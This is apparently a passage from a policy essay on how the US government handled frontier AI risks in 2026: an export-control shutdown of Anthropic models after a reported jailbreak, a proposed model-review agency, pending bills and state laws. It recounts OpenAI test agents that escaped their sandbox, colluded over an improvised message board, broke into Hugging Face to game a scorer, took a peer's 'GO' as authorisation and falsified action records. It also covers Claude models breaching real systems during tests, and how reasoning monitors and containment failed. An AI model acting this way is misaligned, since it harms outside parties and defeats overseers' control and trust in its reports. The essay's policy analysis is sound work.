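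Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The regulation is a poor basis for the order because it concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered all foreigners. A Canadian programmer, for example, lost access because of the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on these grounds.

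The order applied to people inside America through the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule covers any foreigner who is not a lawful permanent resident. It exists because people can take what they learn back to their home countries.

The rule may not apply to someone typing questions into a model, because the regulations require a "release" of "technology" or source code. A model's weights probably count as technology, but a customer never receives them. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a customer who sends a prompt and gets back an answer has not seen the weights, the architecture or the source code, so Anthropic has released none of them. If so, Commerce had no power under this rule to cut off foreigners in the United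 States.

BIS's earlier statements support that reading. In 2016 it said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June.

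The government can answer that an AI model differs from other cloud software because users can partly copy it. In a process called distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review analysis compares distillation to reverse engineering object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is good, though a court might decide that distillation is quicker and more damaging than ordinary reverse engineering.

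Rozenshtein also suggests that the answers themselves could be the technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. An answer that explained how to build such a tool would then be an export when a foreigner received it. This theory fits the danger more closely, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers but not harmless ones, such as help with a spreadsheet. To ban all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The legal question would then depend on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

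A simpler case for the order is that a frontier model is exactly the sort of dual-use capability that export controls exist to govern. Loveless describes it this way in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* and points out that export controls have always reached intangible technology and software. This explains why Congress might want Commerce to have the power, but it does not settle whether Congress has already granted it. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Members would have had little need for the bill if they thought existing law already covered such use.

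The procedure was doubtful too. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer addresses one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, but it does not explain why Lutnick cited the emerging-technology provision without following its usual process.

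### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

A court could have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and employed software developers in Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

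Legion argued that no statute gave Commerce this power. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had discussed the doctrine in February, when it struck down tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers. If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, officials would have trouble regulating models through export law.

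Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. No judge ruled on the order. Diana Shutzer, a lawyer at Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, warned that companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for a client, but the law is indeed no clearer than it was in June. An emergency order that lasts less than three weeks can do serious damage and still end before a court reaches the legal question, which leaves officials free to use the same theory again.

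### Can emergency powers replace regulation?

Michael argues that new rules are unnecessary because the executive can already stop a dangerous model. "I think you can count on this administration, this president to act with urgency," he said in October. Kessler told the House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The June order supports their argument about speed. The models went offline little more than a day after Jassy's warning, and no ordinary rulemaking could have moved that quickly.

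The order also led Anthropic to retrain its classifier to block the reported technique. The company promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and lend staff and computing power to joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

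Kessler told the committee that developers now understood that BIS could restrict their models if they ignored the process in Trump's June 2 order. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

But this does not seem like an alternative to regulation. Most proposed laws would also require early access for testers and prompt reports of serious failures. The government obtained these from one company, Anthropic, by switching off its best products, and Anthropic could later withdraw its promise because it is voluntary. Kessler himself expects the government to write more rules for frontier model releases.

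The new classifier was a smaller gain than it appears. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could still get the help it blocks from several other models. It also blocks more harmless requests from honest users during everyday programming.

Officials learned of the jailbreak only because a private company happened to look and chose to report it. This supports regular testing, but only weakly, because the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and reportedly approved it, and that review did not prevent the June crisis. Officials had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is taken offline, so the favourable review did not protect Anthropic when someone found one. Anthropic says it had warned at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable.

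#### Evidence, proportion and equal treatment

Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. The department has not published the evaluation. A few days after the order, Duncan (2026) reported that the government had not officially explained it. Officials may have had classified reasons, but they could have shared them with Congress in private, and the four House members offered to attend a classified meeting.

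The remedy was also much broader than the problem. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and officials acted because of a bypass that the company fixed with a new classifier. Lutnick did not order a complete shutdown, and Anthropic had already refused milder requests. But he gave the company 90 minutes to sort its customers by nationality, which it could not do. The restriction would also have been easy to evade. The R Street Institute observes that nothing in it stopped an American from using the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner.

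Anthropic had no clear way to challenge the decision, because the letter did not set out an appeal. The company had to bargain with the same officials who had imposed the controls. The House members asked what criteria Lutnick would use to lift the controls and who would decide. When he lifted them, his statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Another developer could not learn from that statement what it would have to do in the same position.

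The government's case is weakest on equal treatment. Jassy had said he was worried about every frontier developer, and GPT-5.5 could reportedly do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, so an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used another model. As Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Yet officials reportedly had no plans to control comparable models.

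The government was also in the middle of its contract dispute with Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection, and the alarm from six companies suggests the concern was genuine. But Pete Hegseth said the controls proved he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. People should not have to wonder whether an official's public grudge against a company affected a security decision. Published criteria that applied to every developer would have protected Anthropic and spared the government that suspicion.

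#### Losses to defenders and allies

Partners were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in important systems. The order left them without their best tool for two weeks, while any attacker with a comparable model could carry on. It was meant to protect American networks, but it also made those networks somewhat harder to defend. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees may have been the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

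Allies lost access under the same terms as adversaries. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American, so a bank in London or a power company in Canada had to wait longer. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was difficult to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Foreign customers also learned that an American official could switch off a product they relied on within hours. Some may now prefer a Chinese open model, which nobody can switch off once they have downloaded it. I have seen no figures showing that customers moved in June, and an 18-day interruption may be too short to make many do so, though a second or third interruption would be more likely to.

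The power to stop a model quickly is still worth having. Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. But an official who wants that power has no reason to oppose rules about when and how to use it. A court may also find that export law does not provide this power, and Michael's argument would then fail because it relies on it.

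### Martijn Rasser's proposal for a review agency

One of the more detailed alternatives comes from Martijn Rasser, who works in the national security world as a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that studies technology and American competition with China. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models. It separates two problems that were conflated in the June episode. The government needs someone credible to judge whether a danger is real, so that officials don't act on claims nobody has checked. It also needs legal authority to act on that judgment, so that officials don't resort to export law again.

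The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release, with outside validation and written findings. For a credible and acute threat, it could start a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a full written decision within 30 days. The government would have to prove its case, the company could go to court, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

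The agency's response would depend on what it found. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to attackers, the agency could limit who used it and require more detailed logs. If a model had dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, the agency would restrict it until the developer fixed the safeguards. It would issue an emergency order only for an acute national security threat. The June jailbreak belonged in the mildest category if Anthropic described it accurately.

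Rasser responds to the objection that three days is too short to examine a frontier model properly by arguing that the agency would only need to check one specific claim against test results from its pre-release review. This seems right for a case like Amazon's report, since Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Checking a claim would be harder if it involved a new kind of danger that the first review had not measured.

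The deadlines would have made less difference in June than one might expect. A 72-hour review that began when Jassy called on Thursday would have ended on Sunday, two days after the shutdown began. Rasser does not say clearly whether the agency could restrict a model during those three days, and an official who feared an attack that weekend would certainly want to. The 30 days allowed for a written decision are longer than the 18-day shutdown. The main improvements would be that the interim restriction could be narrower and that somebody independent would have to confirm the danger.

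Critics say that the industry or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is already captured. In June, a private report from one company's chief executive to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown of another company's products, with no independent check and no public record. He writes that outcomes now depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". To protect the agency, he would give its leaders fixed and staggered terms, require unclassified findings, and make staff wait before taking jobs in the industry. Several competing evaluators would do the outside testing. Congress would fund the agency directly, rather than through fees on the companies, and would have to renew its mandate periodically.

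He is right that refusing to create an agency does not keep companies from influencing decisions, but he goes too far in claiming that the risk of capture would be "strictly less". Amazon competes with Anthropic in some respects but is also one of its largest investors, so its warning is not clear evidence of a company using the government against a competitor. A permanent agency would also make decisions about every frontier model, which would give companies more occasions to lobby it and more reason to hire its staff. His safeguards would reduce this danger. The written findings would help most, because outsiders could use them to compare how the agency had treated similar models.

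Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which he says has about 30 staff. He cites estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million to $100 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter. He concedes that many safety researchers consider the centre too exposed to politics, since the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will, and says Congress should therefore make it independent by law.

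Rasser also thinks the agency would help American companies sell abroad. FedRAMP, a federal programme, lets many agencies rely on the same security approval for a cloud service, and he expects a respected model review to reassure foreign governments in a similar way. Allies could accept American findings instead of repeating the tests, and later agree on common standards and export rules. This depends on trust, which the June order damaged. The Canadian or Dutch government would want to know that an American review protected its access to a model as well as the US government's. Rasser's plan gives foreign governments no vote, but it does give them published reasons and a court to enforce them.

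## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and the bills in Congress

Rasser's agency would do most of its work in the month before a model's release, and so would the reviewers under Trump's June order. While OpenAI was testing its models in July 2026, they broke into another company's computers. A research model did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release it, so no pre-release review would have examined it. Members of Congress were already drafting bills on frontier developers, and the break-in became one of their main arguments.

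### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 8, OpenAI started cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

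Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

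Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete, because the flaw they were supposed to use did not let an attacker in. They soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they had read about the test online and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check. Some agents kept attacking for days after they had the correct flag and gained nothing by it.

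The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. Over the following week, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

Some agents read the message board, concluded that the others were doing something unethical, and left. Others had doubts but easily dropped them. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorisation to continue. The Pentagon plans to use agents in battle and should find that exchange alarming, because an agent that accepts orders from any stranger who sounds confident is a security flaw.

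### The warnings OpenAI missed

An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage on July 5 did not know about the message board. They closed the routes they knew of, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and told the public the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

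OpenAI had weaker safeguards on its own tests than on the products its customers use. It normally monitors the written reasoning of many of its models but did not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. These are OpenAI's own figures. Because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, the monitor might do worse on a new kind of incident.

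After the incident OpenAI paused part of the training of the models it planned to release, though no regulator had ordered it to. On August 26 its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, and the company wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Any assessment of whether rules slow American developers down has to include this delay too, because better containment (isolating a model under test from outside systems) might have prevented it.

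Politicians and prosecutors reacted more slowly. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, and he sent the company 16 questions to answer by October 1, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). On November 16 California sued OpenAI. The state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

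OpenAI behaved fairly well once it understood what had happened. It admitted its part within about a day, published a long technical report and let outside investigators in without any law requiring it. But OpenAI set the terms of their visit. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, looked mainly at one week of July, and could not investigate how the company had handled the warnings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although they write that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they knew while writing that their report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They deserve credit for saying so, and the problem they describe is a good argument for inspectors who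 do not need a company's invitation.

Such inspectors would have a hard job. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

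### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's incidents

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". For a security official, the three-month delay is probably worse than the breach, because a government cannot check its systems for damage from a breach it doesn't know about.

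Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Two leading developers had lost control of models in testing within a few months, so OpenAI's carelessness does not fully explain these failures.

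### Rules for models that nobody has released

Officials cleared GPT-5.6 for general release at about the time these tests began. They reviewed the version customers would get, with its safeguards on, while OpenAI's testers were running the same model with reduced safeguards alongside a research model that officials had no reason to see. No review tied to the release date could have prevented the break-in by itself, but one might have helped indirectly if government testers had run large groups of agents together, noticed a tendency to collude, and warned the company.

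A containment standard would address the cause most directly. The government would require developers to isolate dangerous tests, monitor them and be able to stop them. This would slow research more than release, because engineers would have to rebuild test environments and wait for checks before starting a run. OpenAI has now voluntarily accepted much of that delay. It requires monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning in all training and testing where they can use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

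A law that sets standards for test environments should also require developers to monitor their models and be able to stop them quickly. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment its agents escaped from, and they got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. A statute that described an approved test environment in detail would have allowed one much like it. A requirement for monitoring and rapid shutdown would stay useful for longer, and it would partly answer Scott Kupor's complaint about static rules.

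Incident reports are much less burdensome, and their value depends on whether the law covers near misses. OpenAI went public within about a day of linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so no reporting deadline in any current bill would have led to an earlier disclosure. But a duty to report the escapes seen in late May would have given someone outside the company six weeks to ask why the tests were continuing.

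Inspectors could also look at how developers use their models internally. Reading documents and interviewing staff would slow a company very little, but requiring an inspector's approval before each large experiment would slow it a great deal, and those delays would accumulate from one model to the next. Inspectors would also give spies another target.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the federal bills, on July 23. They developed it as part of a broader package called the Great American AI Act, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that the Hugging Face attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents (*Lawmakers introduce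 bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It counts as "large" if, over the past three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI, and as "very large" if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This could become a weakness if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

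All frontier developers would have to publish a safety report when they release a model, and tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

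Each of the largest companies would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its precautions were good enough and report at least every six months. To meet the standard, a model's expected benefits must exceed its catastrophic risk. The verifier would examine internal use as well as public release. It could not stop a release, but it would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

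The bill is far from a licensing system, since a developer could publish its safety report on the day of release and would not need anyone's approval. It also accommodates the armed forces. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk, and a developer could supply a model confidentially for national security reasons and send its safety report only to the Under Secretary. The bill therefore gives officials little reason to fear that Congress will delay the Pentagon's next model.

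It is less clear whether the bill would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in early enough. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but does not define the phrase. The attack surely qualifies, but the 72 hours for reporting begin only when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and in late May OpenAI could have argued that a few stray messages were a bug. The reports would also go to the U.S. government, so the bill would not have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia about its Medicare portal.

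#### Emergency orders under the bill

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and the Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days. No official, including the president, could lawfully restrict a model for that reason in any other way. Lutnick's June order against Anthropic met few of these requirements.

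The bill would have protected Anthropic less than this suggests. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, longer than the 18-day June shutdown. Until the order became final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. Anthropic could have requested a hearing, but the Secretary would have had 30 days to hold it and decide. Also, the clause that makes this process the only lawful route covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground.

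Even so, the bill would give officials who want emergency powers clear authority in place of a doubtful reading of export law. It would back that authority with fines of up to $10 million a day and prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations. Ordinary breaches of the reporting and verification duties would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General would enforce the law, along with state attorneys general who opted in. But the bill would put Commerce in charge and give the NSA and the Pentagon no formal part in the decision, although those agencies know most about cyberattacks.

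#### Containment and the kill switch

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) that the bill assumes outside assessors will make sure containment is in place, and that he was trying to add explicit guidelines in September. At the same think tank, Hugging Face's public policy manager, Ian Reynolds, asked for standard rules on disclosure, a more modest change.

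Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had already introduced a separate incident-reporting bill in June, have proposed a rival approach, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would cover companies with at least $500 million in revenue from AI, according to POLITICO's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (2026), and require them to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this bill gives an intelligence official a formal advisory role. A company that ignored an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

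The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced the bill, but the bill might not apply to a similar break-in. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the department can generally act only on incidents that happen outside structured testing. The timing probably explains this limit. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Exempting tests seems sensible if they stay inside the laboratory. The sponsors could fix the bill by exempting only tests that do not affect outsiders.

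### The Senate bill on Pentagon contractors

In October, Republican Jim Banks of Indiana and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, both members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed using the Pentagon's contracts instead of a general law. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

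Contractors would have to tell the department how they secure their models, who can access the weights, and whether a model has evaded safeguards or acted on its own in worrying ways. They would certify every 90 days that this information is still accurate. They would report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that it was material.

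Banks and Gillibrand want the same reports for different reasons. Banks says the bill will protect against adversaries who want to steal American technology and give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". Gillibrand warns that the department is deploying very powerful technology "without commonsense guardrails". This may be the easiest of the bills for a defence official to accept, because it doesn't delay purchases and it gives the information to the Pentagon itself.

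The bill would also address the D.C. Circuit majority's worry about Anthropic's next model, because a department that received regular reports on a supplier's models would have better grounds for trusting or rejecting the next one. Because the duty would be in statute, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The bill's main limit is that companies without a large defence contract would have no duty to the Pentagon. Anthropic might be one of them, since the department has excluded it.

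Vincent notes that defence officials want AI to help them make decisions faster in war. That is a reason to adopt models quickly, which is compatible with requiring a report every 90 days. The officials who have spoken most plainly against new rules, Emil Michael and the export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler, were talking about regulation in general. Their objections are much stronger against some of these bills than others, and it would help Congress if they said which provisions they thought harmful.

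### Disclosure of AI's role in research, and a ban

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a proposal in October that deals with an earlier stage of development. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The group aimed it at federal policymakers while a White House task force was working out the government's relationship with developers. The proposal came from outside Congress, and no agency enforces it.

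National security officials have their own reason to want this information. If AI speeds up AI development, a country's lead could grow or vanish faster than anyone expects, and officials need to know that when they plan around the present lead. A disclosure rule would not slow the research. Companies would probably object that they need secrecy, since how a developer uses AI in its own research may be among its most valuable secrets. Confidential reports to a few cleared officials would meet most of that objection, but they would not inform the public.

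Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a much more sweeping bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would apply to models already in use.

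The argument about China applies fully to this bill, unless the two governments agreed on a ban together. Supporters can answer that winning a race to build something nobody can control would not make the country safer, and that answer is harder to dismiss after the events of July. Still, an official could consistently oppose the ban to protect the American lead and support the FRONTIER Act. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Enforcing that ban would first require something like the disclosure plan, so that officials could see what research developers are doing.

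### Status in Congress

None of these bills was law at the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and the bill was still there in early September. That month Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee but not reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both a lack of agreement in Congress and Trump's continued opposition to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections.

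Bills lapse if they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors must start again. In preparation for the new Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for a new bipartisan AI safety law on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

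### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three states have enacted rules for frontier developers, despite Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and it protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

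New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same date, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

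The state and federal measures differ most in how quickly a company must report an incident:

| Measure | Who must report | Deadline | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, above $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | In force from January 1, 2027 |
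| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | House bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with at least $500 million in revenue from such AI | 15 days | House bill |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Contractors with $100 million or more in Pentagon AI deals | 72 hours, or seven days for worrying behaviour | Senate bill |

The definitions matter at least as much as the deadlines. California's law, as enacted in 2025, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in physically hurt no one, so OpenAI may not have had to report it to the state as a loss of control. The FRONTIER Act does not require injury, so it is stricter on this point. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the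 federal bill would impose a nearly identical duty.

None of the three states requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. California's law had been in force for nearly a year by December, and American developers kept releasing stronger models throughout that time. Compliance may still have taken up staff time without delaying releases. But officials who predict that reporting rules will let China take the lead should be able to show some evidence of that effect in California.

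The FRONTIER Act would override much of this state legislation. It would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers on safety disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. Suits like California's against OpenAI could continue if they rest on general law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had already warned that the parent bill's language could displace the three state laws. A critical essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reports that the sponsor's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists all three by name. However, a state could argue that the act does not override its existing duties because they are not "new".

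The essay's main objection is that a court might strike down the federal disclosure duties, perhaps on free-speech grounds, and leave the ban on state laws standing. One sentence added to the bill could make the ban depend on the duties. The timetable creates a similar problem. The bill sets no later start date for its limits on the states, so they would apply as soon as it became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for receiving incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. For the first six months, a company whose agents escaped from a test might have no duty to report it to either the state or federal government. Congress could avoid that by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

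## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

While the bills waited in committee, the White House and the largest developers made their own arrangement. It followed a request that Trump turned down. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei publicly called for slower AI development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the call.

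Each of the CEOs could have slowed his own company without asking anyone, but a company that slows alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. A government can remove both obstacles. Many voters would have welcomed a slowdown. In a mid-September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

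Trump did not want a slower pace, and on September 29 he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He met technology executives over lunch the same day and emerged with a one-page safety agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

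### The accord of September 29

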